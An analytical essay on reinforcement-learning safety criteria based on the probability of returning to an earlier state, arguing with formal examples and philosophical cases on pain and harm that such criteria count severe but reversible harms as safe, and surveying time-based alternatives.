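# Severe but reversible harms and definitions of safety based on the probability of return

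## The definition of safety as the probability of getting back

A return-probability criterion defines an artificial agent's action as safe if the agent, trying its best, could afterwards get back to an earlier state with high enough probability. The idea comes from robotics, where a machine that learns by trial and error may break itself before it has learned anything useful. As a general account of safety, the criterion is stranger, because it can count harms as safe if they leave a way back. Examples include severe pain that soon passes, a power cut that ends after two days, and the destruction of a wall that somebody rebuilds at ruinous expense. Counting the time, cost or suffering along the way might fix this, depending on what exactly the criterion measures.

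### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers usually model the program's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. For a toy helicopter, the states might be "on the ground", "hovering" and "crashed", and taking the action "climb" from the ground might lead to hovering nine times in ten and to a crash once in ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on what happened earlier.

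A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Given a policy and a starting state, the model gives a probability for every future course of events. Most versions also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy. A town where every street connects to every other is ergodic for a driver, but adding a ramp into a pit with no way out would make it non-ergodic. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that almost all methods available at the time for exploring an unknown environment had guarantees that assumed ergodicity. In an ergodic environment, they wrote, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Real machines do not operate in such environments.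 A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover by itself, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up unaided.

### Delta-safe policies

Their remedy starts from a home state $s_0$, such as the helicopter intact on the ground. The agent leaves home and explores under an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At the recall time $T$, perhaps because fuel is running low, it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$, which is meant only to get it home from wherever it is. Moldovan and Abbeel call the outbound policy δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ. The user chooses the safety level δ, and a higher δ is stricter. Moldovan and Abbeel did not require certainty, because in most environments some very unlucky run of events could always break the machine.

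In symbols, the outbound policy is δ-safe if and only if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{s} \Pr(S_T = s \mid \pi_o, P)\; h_P(s, \pi_r)\Big] \ge \delta .$$

The term $h_P(s, \pi_r)$ is the probability that the agent ever reaches home if it starts from state $s$ and follows the return policy, given the transition probabilities $P$. The sum averages this probability over the possible values of $S_T$, the agent's state at the recall time. The agent does not know $P$ for sure, so the expectation in front averages the result over β, its belief about $P$.

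For example, suppose that at the moment of recall the helicopter is hovering low with probability 0.7, hovering high with probability 0.2 and crashed with probability 0.1. It lands safely every time from a low hover, four times in five from a high hover, and never after a crash. The probability of a safe landing is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.86, so the policy is safe at level 0.8 but not at level 0.9.

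The condition requires only that a return policy exists, not that the agent follows it. The return can take any number of steps, and an arrival after two million counts the same as one after two, although Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant with a time limit in their discussion. The states the agent passes through on the way out or back are given no separate weight.

Some of the definition's awkwardness is deliberate. Safety has to be a property of policies, so a list of safe states would not be enough. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and the same action. The policies differ in what the agent does next and how often it repeats a risky move. The definition also requires a single return policy that works on average across all the environments the agent thinks possible. If home lies up in one possible world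 and left in another, a way back exists in both, but an agent that does not know which world it is in does not know which way to take.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting home. They first find the best return policy and a guaranteed minimum chance of return from each state. Then they look for the most informative exploration policy whose average guarantee stays above δ.

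They tested this on a simulated rover crossing a map of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so many descents were one-way. Ordinary exploration soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of the height map by 3,214 units of entropy, compared with 7,680 for safe exploration at level 0.98 and 35,975 at level 0.70, so the constraint helped the rover learn. This is good evidence for the definition in the kind of case it was made for, where the only danger is getting stuck and no state hurts anybody.

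Just after the formula, Moldovan and Abbeel briefly note that in an ergodic environment, any policy is δ-safe for any δ. Wherever the agent is when it is recalled, some policy takes it home with probability 1, so the average probability of return is also 1. This matters little for a lone helicopter, but for an agent among people it means that the constraint rules out nothing if everything is recoverable.

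### Reachability and learned resets

The same quantity turns up elsewhere under other names. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents that avoid needless disruption, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, E\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

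where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, every arrival counts as 1, however late, and failure to arrive counts as 0. The expression then reduces to undiscounted reachability:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, P\left(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\right).$$

This is the return probability again, for one pair of states. A $\gamma_r$ below 1 gives later arrivals less weight. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, δ-safety means that the average of $R(S_T;s_0)$ is at least δ.

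Krakovna and colleagues use the number differently. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, and one candidate is $1 - R$, the unreachability of a baseline state. A hard constraint would forbid an agent from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough. They point out that the undiscounted penalty applies only to irreversible transitions, but they object that it treats all of these alike. An agent that has broken one vase already receives the maximum penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more doesn't increase it.

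*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of return for single actions. An action's "degree of reversibility" is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state in which the agent took it. An action is reversible if and only if this degree equals 1. One of the paper's algorithms estimates the degree from experience and rejects actions whose estimate falls below a threshold.

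The best-known version in robot learning is *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), which aims to reduce the human labour of resetting a robot's surroundings. A robot that practises a task needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt, and if it knocks the object off the table, learning stops until a person picks it up. The method therefore trains a forward policy to attempt the task and, at the same time, a reset policy to restore the starting conditions. Before the robot takes an action proposed by the forward policy, the program checks the reset policy's value for that action, $Q_{reset}(s,a)$. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{min}$, the program performs an "early abort", blocking the action and handing control to the reset policy.

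If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, then, as Eysenbach and colleagues explain, the reset value is the probability that the reset will succeed, and $Q_{min}$ corresponds to δ. The correspondence is looser in their larger simulated tasks, where the reset reward measures things like distance from the start. The value also depends on the reset policy the robot has learned so far. A robot with little training will abort actions that a well-trained one could undo, and the permitted region grows with practice.

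In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening the task. When a simulated arm learned to push a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. Both experiments measured saved labour. Eysenbach and colleagues say that "the sequences of actions that are reversible are safe", but they offer this as an intuition and do not test it. They also admit that the method treats all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

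### Resets and rollback in 2025 and 2026

This line of work remains active. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), which describes a self-improving robot system built on vision-language models, begins its history of the field with learned resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent ends each attempt, successful or not, with a series of tool calls that restore the scene. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* trains forward and reset policies together and aims not to need task-specific knowledge of which states are irreversible.

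*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests how well such methods avoid irreversible states. In its simulated tasks, a number ρ, from 0 to 1, sets the extent of the irreversible region, while the goal stays attainable. In the simplest task, the agent must pass a sink that pulls harder than the agent can push. A "reset oracle" checks whether a state is recoverable by saving the simulation, searching for a way back, and then restoring the saved state. The main score is the absorption rate, the share of trials that end in a state with no way back. At ρ = 1, agents trained with Leave no Trace ended in the sink almost every time, so a learned reset value can be badly wrong where a mistake can't be undone.

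Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shield that estimates the discounted probability of return and takes over when it drops below a threshold. The shield reduced absorption from 0.63 to zero at ρ = 0.25 and from 0.85 to 0.21 at ρ = 0.5, but made almost no difference at ρ = 0.75. A shield with access to the oracle kept absorption at zero throughout, which suggests that the learned estimate and recovery policy caused the failures. With a robot arm pushing a cube near a table edge, even the oracle did not help, because the arm could not reach round to stop the sliding cube.

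Their control experiment is more telling for the present subject. To show that irreversibility, and not the difficulty of the task, caused the failures, they fitted the table with a tray that catches the object within the arm's reach. The object left the table just as often as before, and the absorption rate stayed at zero. As an experimental control this is exactly right. As a measure of safety, it gives a fall onto the tray the same score as no fall. (Their dataset does record how many steps recovery takes, but the absorption rate takes no account of it.)

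*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) equips a learning agent with an estimate Φ of the chance that it will return to a state within $K$ steps, and a rollback operator that restores the previous state when a move turns out much worse than expected. In one test world, a grid with a cliff along one edge, the agent loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 100 for a step over the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. With both the estimate and the operator, falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004, and the average score improved from about −400 to −180.

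Rollback accounted for all of the improvement. Alone it scored −175, slightly better than the full system, while the reversibility estimate alone scored −428, worse than no safeguard. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the estimate's poor score to frequent resets and moves that lead nowhere, which mislead it. For example, an agent that steps over the cliff edge from the starting square incurs a penalty of 100, but it returns to that square at once, so the move is perfectly reversible by the definition of Φ.

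The published average cost appears to leave out moves that the agent took back, which don't count even as ordinary steps. The agent with both devices averaged 182.9 steps and 3.4 rollbacks per episode. Subtracting the rollbacks from the steps and adding 99 for each of the rare remaining falls gives 179.8, the reported average cost. This convention is fair in a simulator that can restore any earlier state, but outside one, the fall would have happened.

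Some papers do not rely on the ability to return alone. In *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), a one-tenth-scale model car learns to race by crashing and recovering, but it is penalized for each crash and also loses time. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) keeps the return condition but also requires every state the agent visits to meet a safety threshold, so the route back must be safe too. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the same two conditions for a Mars rover with little computing power. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return condition to uncertain transitions, where a single step may throw the agent off its path. Using the threshold requires a measurable safety feature, such as the steepness of the ground,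 and a starting region already known to be safe. Return probability is attractive when nobody can say in advance what to measure, because it does not require a predefined safety feature.

### Four actions

A small example shows what the criterion permits. An agent starts in a home state where all is well and can take one of four actions. A harm function assigns each state a number for how bad it is to spend one step there. Restoration, which brings the affected thing back to its earlier condition, takes money or labour, measured in the same units as harm. These resources come from outside the model, so spending them does not itself prevent the return.

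In "Pain", somebody suffers intensely for a single step. In "Outage", a service goes down for 50 steps, causing mild harm at each step. In "Repair", a wall cracks in an empty building, and rebuilding it takes 5 steps and bothers nobody but is very expensive. In "Scratch", a panel is permanently marked on the back, where no one will ever look. Restoration always succeeds in the first three cases.

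| Action | Steps until restoration | Harm per step | Cost of restoration | Return probability | Passes at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Outage | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Repair | 5 | 0 | 200 | 1 | Yes |
| Scratch | Never | 0 | No restoration possible | 0 | No |

Any δ above 0 gives the same verdicts as 0.95, and so does each of the basic versions of the criterion. If the recall comes straight after the action, Pain, Outage and Repair are δ-safe at every level. Their undiscounted unreachability penalty is 0, and their degree of reversibility is 1. A fully trained reset policy with a reward of 1 for success would have a reset value of 1 for each of them, so no early abort would occur. Scratch gets the worst possible score on all these measures.

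If the agent can't use Scratch, the environment becomes ergodic, because the agent can get from home to every remaining state and back. Moldovan and Abbeel's remark then applies in full. A policy that inflicts Pain, restores the victim and inflicts Pain again, for as long as the agent runs, is δ-safe at δ = 1.

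## Why getting back does not show that no harm was done

An agent that hurts somebody, restores them and hurts them again passes the test at δ = 1. The verdict looks absurd, but a short argument leads to it, and each step is easy to accept while thinking about helicopters:

1. If the agent can undo an action, the world can afterwards be as it was before.
2. If the world is as it was before, nobody is worse off.
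3. So an action that the agent can undo is safe.

The argument has two gaps. Premise 2 applies only once somebody has actually restored the world, but premise 1 is only about what the agent could restore. Premise 2 also covers only how people end up, so it leaves out anyone who was worse off in the meantime.

### What the agent could restore and what it will restore

The definitions require only that a way back exists, not that the agent takes it.

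Suppose the service in Outage stays down until the agent restarts it, but the agent is busy with other work and never does. After 1,000 steps, users have suffered 1,000 units of harm instead of 50. The return probability has been 1 at every step, because the agent could have restarted the service at any time. Delay never lowers the score as long as the agent can still make the repair.

An actual return may also be very brief. In Moldovan and Abbeel's formula, the agent gets full credit for reaching home once, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. An agent that brought the service up for a single step and then took it down again would still get full credit.

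A designer could easily close this gap by requiring that the agent will return, with probability at least δ, under the policy it actually follows. The robots in Eysenbach and colleagues' Leave no Trace behave in a similar way. They run a reset policy after each attempt, so they at least try to put things back. But Pain, Outage and Repair would still satisfy the revised definition, because in the original example restoration does take place.

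### Worse off in the meantime

Over three steps, an agent that waits is in the states home, home, home, and an agent that takes the action Pain is in the states home, pain, home. The harm function gives 0, 0, 0 for the first path and 0, 100, 0 for the second. A test that depends only on where a path can end gives both paths the same result, although adding up the harm along each path would distinguish them.

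Philosophers disagree about what counts as harm, and Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* sets out the main options. On the comparative account, people suffer harm if and only if they are worse off. On the non-comparative account, they suffer harm if and only if they are badly off. On Unruh's hybrid account, either condition is enough. The victim of Pain is badly off during the painful step and worse off than one step earlier, so the victim meets both conditions and suffers harm on the hybrid account.

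Whether someone counts as having suffered a harm can depend on which times are compared. Unruh's later paper, *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses a man called Cesar whose well-being drops. Unruh holds that Cesar suffers a harm at the later time because he is worse off then than he was before, even if the drop has a natural cause. If Cesar recovers an hour later, it is still true that he was worse off during the drop than before it.

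So premise 2 holds only where a person's condition at the end is all that counts. If the agent actually returns home and every state on the way has a harm of 0, the argument works, as it would for the simulated rover on Mars.

### Pain that nobody remembers

Pain is the hard case because there is nothing to repair, whereas rebuilding a cracked wall removes the crack that made it bad. Most people believe that pain is bad solely because of how it hurts, which *Pain's Evils* calls the "kernel view". If they are right, all of the badness has occurred by the time the pain ends, and later comfort does not reduce it. Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, also argues that this badness does not depend on the sufferer's other desires and that a detached observer can recognise it.

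A defender of the criterion can reply that ordinary pain leaves traces, above all memories, so a person who remembers being tortured is not in the state they were in before. A sufficiently detailed model would therefore give torture a low return probability, and the verdict on Pain would result from using a crude model. Testing this reply requires a case of severe pain that leaves no trace.

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, built such a case from a real medical disaster. Curare paralyses every voluntary muscle but does not dull pain. In the 1940s some doctors mistook it for a general anaesthetic and operated on patients who had received nothing else. The patients lay still, but when the drug wore off, they complained that they had been conscious throughout and had felt every stroke of the scalpel. Their doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most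 of them were infants and small children. The profession believed them only after a doctor underwent an elaborate test under curare himself.

Dennett then imagined adding an amnestic that would have no effect for some hours and afterwards erase all memory of them. Patients given "curare-cum-amnestic" would suffer exactly as the earlier ones did, but they would wake with no complaint and could not tell from their own experience that they had not had an anaesthetic. He thought most people would intuitively find the mixture an unacceptable substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few who were quite ready to accept it, and he suspected that they were confusing pain with its outward signs.

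The case has some basis in medical practice. A prominent anaesthesiologist told Dennett that when he and his colleagues thought a patient might have been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine, a drug that can cause amnesia, "to get us off the hook", though it did not always work.

The problem for the criterion is worse if curare-cum-amnestic is "cheaper and safer" than a general anaesthetic, because the criterion can then rule out the anaesthetic as well as permit the curare. Count patients as back if they leave the hospital well and remember nothing of the operation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the anaesthetic kills one patient in 100,000 and the curare mixture one in 200,000, and that everyone else gets back. The return probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.999995, so both drugs pass at δ = 0.9999. If a cautious hospital raises δ to 0.999992, only the curare mixture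 passes. Making the criterion stricter doesn't protect patients from agony, and in this case it excludes the drug that would.

Dennett asks how anyone knows that real anaesthetics stop pain, and reports a theory that an anaesthetic may work by making the patient forget each moment as it passes. The brain then never finishes recognising the pain, and on this theory unrecognised pain is not pain. If the theory is right, forgetting can prevent suffering, but only if it happens while the patient would otherwise be suffering. The amnestic in the curare case takes effect hours too late to prevent the suffering.

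Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case for a different purpose. A patient needs an operation that always succeeds but is extremely painful, and he cannot have an anaesthetic because he must cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up not knowing whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. While a nurse goes to find out, he hopes that he has already had the ten-hour operation.

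Parfit says that the drug does not remove the patient's reason to be concerned about a future operation. If it did, someone who knows he is about to die would have no reason to mind learning that his death will be painful, since he won't remember that pain either. Some writers hold that a "double dose of amnesia", where the sufferer has no memories of his life during the pain and no memories of the pain later, is as good as an anaesthetic. Parfit calls this claim controversial, and it doesn't apply to his patient, who keeps all his memories during surgery.

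Yet the patient's hope for the ten hours gives the defender some support. In another of Parfit's cases, a man learns that he has just been through a month of very painful treatment, which a drug made him forget. Parfit thinks the man would regret the wasted month but would regard the agony itself with "complete indifference". If even the victim doesn't mind, it may seem odd to insist on his behalf that something terrible happened.

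The victim is indifferent to the pain only after it has ended, but an agent decides whether to inflict it beforehand, when the victim has all of it still to come. Parfit says that the same man would be extremely distressed to learn that such a month lay ahead of him. The later indifference also doesn't measure how bad the pain was. The patient in the hospital would rather have had ten hours of agony yesterday than have one hour today, but it doesn't follow that ten hours of agony are milder than one. Parfit uses this preference to show that most people care whether a pain is past or future, apart from how much it hurts. A criterion that adopted the victim's view from after the event would approve of any torture that was over and forgotten.

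### Hurts, harms and whole lives

One could still deny that a passing pain is a harm in the sense that matters for safety. The usual authority for separating harms from mere hurts is the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm and Self-Interest* uses the definition that a person suffers harm when somebody invades one of his interests. A person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, so that he gains or loses depending on how it turns out. Some interests are in things everyone needs to pursue their goals, such as health and enough money. Others are in the goals themselves, such as raising a family or writing a book. A passing desire, such as the wish to go to the cinema, does not create an interest, and Feinberg notes that people are often disappointed or even frustrated without suffering harm.

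A pinprick hardly seems worth calling a harm because it interferes with nobody's health or plans. A definition of safety that treated every pinprick as a breach would forbid vaccination, so a sensible definition needs some way of allowing small hurts.

Severe pain that lasts for weeks is clearly a harm on Feinberg's account, because someone in agony cannot pursue much else. One step of severe pain that leaves no trace is harder to classify. It does not disrupt the person's work or family life, so on a narrow reading it is only a very bad hurt, not a harm. But Feinberg allows a want to create an interest if it is stable and deep-rooted, and the wish not to be in agony is among the most stable and deep-rooted wants. On that reading, the pain invades an interest while it lasts. Either way, the distinction between hurt and harm does not support the return-probability criterion, because a pinprick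 and an hour of torture with amnesia are equally reversible but differ in how much is at stake for the person.

Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, develops Feinberg's account in a way that clearly conflicts with premise 2. For Cohen, a harm is an event in which somebody's interests are wrongfully set back, regardless of how bad the resulting state is. He agrees that pain is not sufficient for harm, and his examples are the ache after a hard workout, a stubbed toe, a hangover and a blow from a branch of one's own tree. These are not harms because nobody has wronged the sufferer, and how soon the sufferer recovers makes no difference. Cohen also thinks people clearly have an interest in not suffering pain. So on his view, an agent that wrongfully inflicts severe pain has done harm even if the resulting state is perfect.

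Even on the narrow reading of Feinberg, something that is not a harm can still be a cause for concern. In *Offense to Others*, as Wikipedia's *Joel Feinberg* recounts, he describes a bus ride on which the passengers must put up with one revolting scene after another. He asks whether experiences can be harmless in themselves and yet so unpleasant that people may demand the law's protection from them. A philosopher who kept the word "harm" for lasting setbacks would still need another word for what happens to the patient under curare, and a designer would still want the agent to avoid it.

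The comparative account can also be applied to whole lives. On this version, an event harms someone if it makes their life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. If the actual life differs from the alternative only by containing an extra hour of agony, it is worse by exactly as much as the hour was bad, even though an hour is a tiny part of eighty years. To conclude that nothing was lost, one would have to judge lives only by their larger shape, by what people achieved and whom they loved, and give the hours no weight of their own.

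Whole-life comparison matters when the pain brings a benefit. Parfit's patient suffers ten hours of pain but gains a cure, and if the cure outweighs the pain, the operation leaves his life better overall. The comparison also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another cause would have produced the same pain at the same moment, the agent's action does not make the victim's life worse, although on the non-comparative account the victim still suffers harm while the pain lasts. These disagreements are real, but they do not concern whether the victim can return to an earlier state.

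### Experiments on animals

Lawmakers have had to grade suffering and death separately in at least one field. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) protects animals used for scientific purposes. Article 15 requires member states to ensure that every procedure is classified as "non-recovery", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The directive's eighth annex, *Severity Classification of Procedures*, bases the grade on the pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm an individual animal is expected to experience "during the course of the procedure".

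A non-recovery procedure takes place entirely under general anaesthesia, and the animal never regains consciousness. A mild one is likely to cause short-term mild pain, suffering or distress, or does not significantly impair the animal's well-being. An animal may live through a severe procedure and recover. Setting the classes beside the return probability, with the animal's condition beforehand as home, shows how little one measure reveals about the other:

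| Procedure | Suffering during it | Return probability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | None, if the anaesthetic works | 0 |
| Mild, animal recovers fully | Slight | 1 |
| Severe, animal recovers fully | Severe | 1 |
| Severe, animal dies | Severe | 0 |

A researcher who had to satisfy only the return-probability criterion could carry out a severe procedure that the animal survives, but not a painless one that kills it. A proposal for severity classes on the website of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) instead grades procedures by the most severe effects an animal is likely to experience once researchers have done what they can to reduce them. The grade therefore doesn't depend on whether the animal recovers.

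Permanence does matter in the directive. "Lasting harm" is one of the factors that determine the grade, and Article 15 also bans procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress if this is likely to be long-lasting and nobody can ameliorate it, subject to a safeguard clause. The directive therefore treats lasting suffering as worse than brief suffering, but it still counts brief suffering. The classes measure what the animal experiences and do not put a value on its life, so they do not imply that painless killing is harmless.

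The non-recovery class also depends on the anaesthetic really stopping the pain, which is Dennett's puzzle again. He was uneasy about the common use of drugs such as ketamine on animals, because they produce a kind of stupor without shutting down the brain's arousal system. If an animal suffers under such a drug and then dies, nobody can learn of it from a later complaint or change in behaviour.

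### Adding the past to the state

The defender's earlier answer suggests a repair. If the criterion goes wrong because the model's state description omits past pain, the designer can add the past to that description. The agent then cannot return to a state in which nobody has suffered, so Pain fails. Whether this repair works depends on how much of the past the designer includes.

The most natural repair is to add the victims' memories to what must be restored. Causing pain then fails the safety test as long as the victim remembers it. But an agent that can administer an amnestic can erase the memory, which raises the return probability back to 1. The drug then counts as a method of restoration, much as the doctors used scopolamine, and the agent has a reason to give it to anyone it hurts.

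To prevent this, the designer can put the complete history of the world into the state. No drug can change that, but nothing else can either. Each step adds an entry, so the agent can never visit the same state twice, and even waiting quietly at home takes it to a new state from which there is no way back. Moldovan and Abbeel assume for convenience that the recall time is exponentially distributed. In a model with discrete steps, this amounts to a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the recall comes. With the full history in the state, the agent counts as home only if the recall comes before it has done anything at all, so every policy has the same score:

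$$\Pr(T = 0) = 1 - \gamma .$$

With γ = 0.99, that score is 0.01. Any δ above 0.01 forbids every policy, including doing nothing, and any δ at or below it permits every policy, including endless torture.

A more careful designer would record only the harm. Let $H_t$ be the total harm so far and $h(s_t)$ the harm in the current state, so that

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + h(s_t).$$

If harm is never negative, this total can never fall. Waiting in a harmless home state does not change the total, so waiting is still reversible. Pain permanently raises the total from 0 to 100. The table shows the probability of return after each action, for each description of the state, if nobody uses an amnestic.

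| Action | Ordinary state | With victims' memories | With total harm | With full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording total harm gives the most reasonable column, but it has two defects. A pinprick raises the total just as irreversibly as an hour of agony, so the criterion forbids both. And if somebody is always in a little pain, the total rises at every step whatever the agent does, so the agent again has no permissible action. The designer could allow a return to any state in which the total is below some limit. That rule would work, but the limit on harm would then decide the verdicts on Pain and Outage, and applying it requires a harm function, which the return probability was supposed to make unnecessary.

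### Leaving ordinary harm to the reward

A better reply is that the criterion was never meant to work alone. Moldovan and Abbeel use it as a constraint on an agent that is also maximising something else. In outline, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi_o,\,\pi_r}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,(r_t + \xi_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{return probability} \ge \delta ,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$ and $\xi_t$ is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying things the agent does not yet know well. Nothing stops a designer from making $r_t$ equal to −100 in the painful state. The constraint would then keep the agent out of traps, while the reward made it pay for ordinary harm.

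It is sensible to discourage reversible harms through the reward rather than the constraint, but this means that a δ-safe policy need not be safe in the everyday sense. The penalty of 100 for Pain gives the agent its only reason to avoid Pain, and that reason remains the same if the constraint is removed. Since the victim's protection comes entirely from the reward, a developer who shows only that an agent can reverse all its actions has not yet shown that anybody is protected.

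The penalty for the harm also has to be set correctly, and the agent weighs it against every other reward. Moldovan and Abbeel do not focus on the exploration objective and use existing ones. One of these, an algorithm called R-MAX, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any transition that is not yet well known. Suppose the largest possible reward is 120 and the agent's only alternative to Pain is to wait for a reward of 0. Trying Pain is then worth 120 − 100 = 20, so the agent tries it. If the transition takes ten trials to count as well known, the victim suffers 1,000 units of harm, and the constraint is satisfied every time.

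The reply suits some versions of the criterion better than others. It fits a helicopter whose designers can list what they want from it, but it fits less well with the work of Krakovna and colleagues, who penalize unreachability because a task reward may leave out things like the vase. A designer who forgot to penalize breaking the vase may also have forgotten to penalize hurting the person standing next to it, and a penalty based on undiscounted reachability will not make up for that if the person recovers.

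A well-chosen reward also cannot correct the criterion where it is too strict. Scratch could save a lot of money, but a hard constraint still forbids it, whatever reward the designer gives it.

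## Counting the time it takes to recover

The return-probability criterion does not account for delay, so an obvious remedy is to count restoration time, the number of steps between the damaging action and restoration. Restoration time can be counted in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two recoveries is rated slower.

### Certain recoveries that take very long

Suppose an action breaks a machine, and at each later step somebody repairs it with probability 0.001. The chance that it is still broken after $n$ steps is $0.999^n$, which shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, so the return probability is 1. The average wait is 1/0.001 = 1,000 steps, and the machine has a 37 per cent chance of still being broken after that many steps. With a repair chance of one in a billion, the average wait would be a billion steps, and the return probability would still be 1.

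The average wait can even be infinite. Suppose an action knocks a marker from 0 to 1 on a line of whole numbers. From then on, the marker moves one place left or right at each step with equal probability, and restoration means reaching 0. Let $h$ be the probability that it ever gets there. Half the time it does so on the first move. Otherwise it is at 2 and must get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, and each of these has probability $h$. So

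$$h = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h^2 ,$$

and the only solution is $h = 1$. The same reasoning for the average number of steps, $m$, gives

$$m = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2m = 1 + m .$$

No finite number satisfies this, so the average is infinite. About 92 per cent of markers return within 100 steps, but rare long absences make the average infinite. After 10,000 steps, 8 in 1,000 markers are still out, and after a million steps, 8 in 10,000 are.

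### Deadlines and average waits

The simplest correction is a deadline. If $N$ is the number of steps until restoration, the designer requires that the agent can achieve

$$P(N \le D) \ge \delta$$

for some limit $D$. With $D = 10$ and δ = 0.95, Pain and Repair pass, while Outage and Scratch fail. The verdict changes abruptly at the limit, so an outage of 10 steps is safe and one of 11 is not.

Another option is to limit the average restoration time under the agent's best policy. This average is an expected hitting time, where the hitting time is the first time a random process reaches a given set of states. Limiting it avoids the abrupt change, but the average is infinite whenever there is any chance of never getting back. A limit would therefore prevent Moldovan and Abbeel's helicopter from flying, because it always has some small chance of crashing.

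The two corrections, a deadline and an average wait, can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders. At δ = 0.95, the marker meets any deadline of 255 steps or more, whereas the broken machine needs a deadline of at least 2,995. The machine is far better by average wait, at 1,000 steps compared with infinity for the marker. A deadline ignores how late the slowest 5 per cent of cases are, while the average depends heavily on them. Which measure matters more depends on what is at stake and can't be determined from the restoration times alone.

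### The minimal time of crisis

Both corrections stop counting at the first return, so they take no account of relapses. Viability theory, the branch of mathematics about steering a system so that it stays within set limits, has a measure without this defect. Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, proposed counting all the time that a system spends outside the limits. If $A$ is the set of acceptable states and $x_u(t)$ is the state at time $t$ under the control $u$, the minimal time of crisis from a starting state $x_0$ is

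$$\theta(x_0) = \inf_{u} \int_0^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\big[x_u(t) \notin A\big]\, dt .$$

The term in the integral is 1 while the system is outside $A$ and 0 while it is inside, and the infimum is the lowest total that any control can achieve. In a model with discrete steps, θ is the smallest possible number of steps outside $A$. Time spent outside $A$ after a relapse also counts toward the total.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre show that finding this number is equivalent to solving an ordinary viability problem with one extra variable. The extra variable is the crisis time remaining, which decreases whenever the system is outside $A$, and θ is the smallest starting value for which it never falls below zero. A designer who includes total harm as a state variable and limits it uses the same method, with harm in place of time.

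The time of crisis can be shorter than the time to a lasting recovery. Bayen and Rapaport (2017), in *About the minimal time crisis problem*, compare it with the shortest time in which the system can reach the viability kernel, the set of states from which some control keeps it inside $A$ forever. The time of crisis is never longer, because the system may spend part of the journey inside $A$ and need not leave $A$ again once it reaches the kernel.

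The difference affects what a controller should do. *About the minimal time crisis problem in the prey-predator Lotka-Volterra model* considers a population of prey and predators, with a manager who can influence how many predators die. The system is in crisis when prey are too scarce. The plan that reaches the viability kernel soonest does not always minimize the time in crisis, and according to *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model*, it leads to more time in crisis from a large set of starting points. So an agent that always took the fastest route to full recovery could make the shortage last longer.

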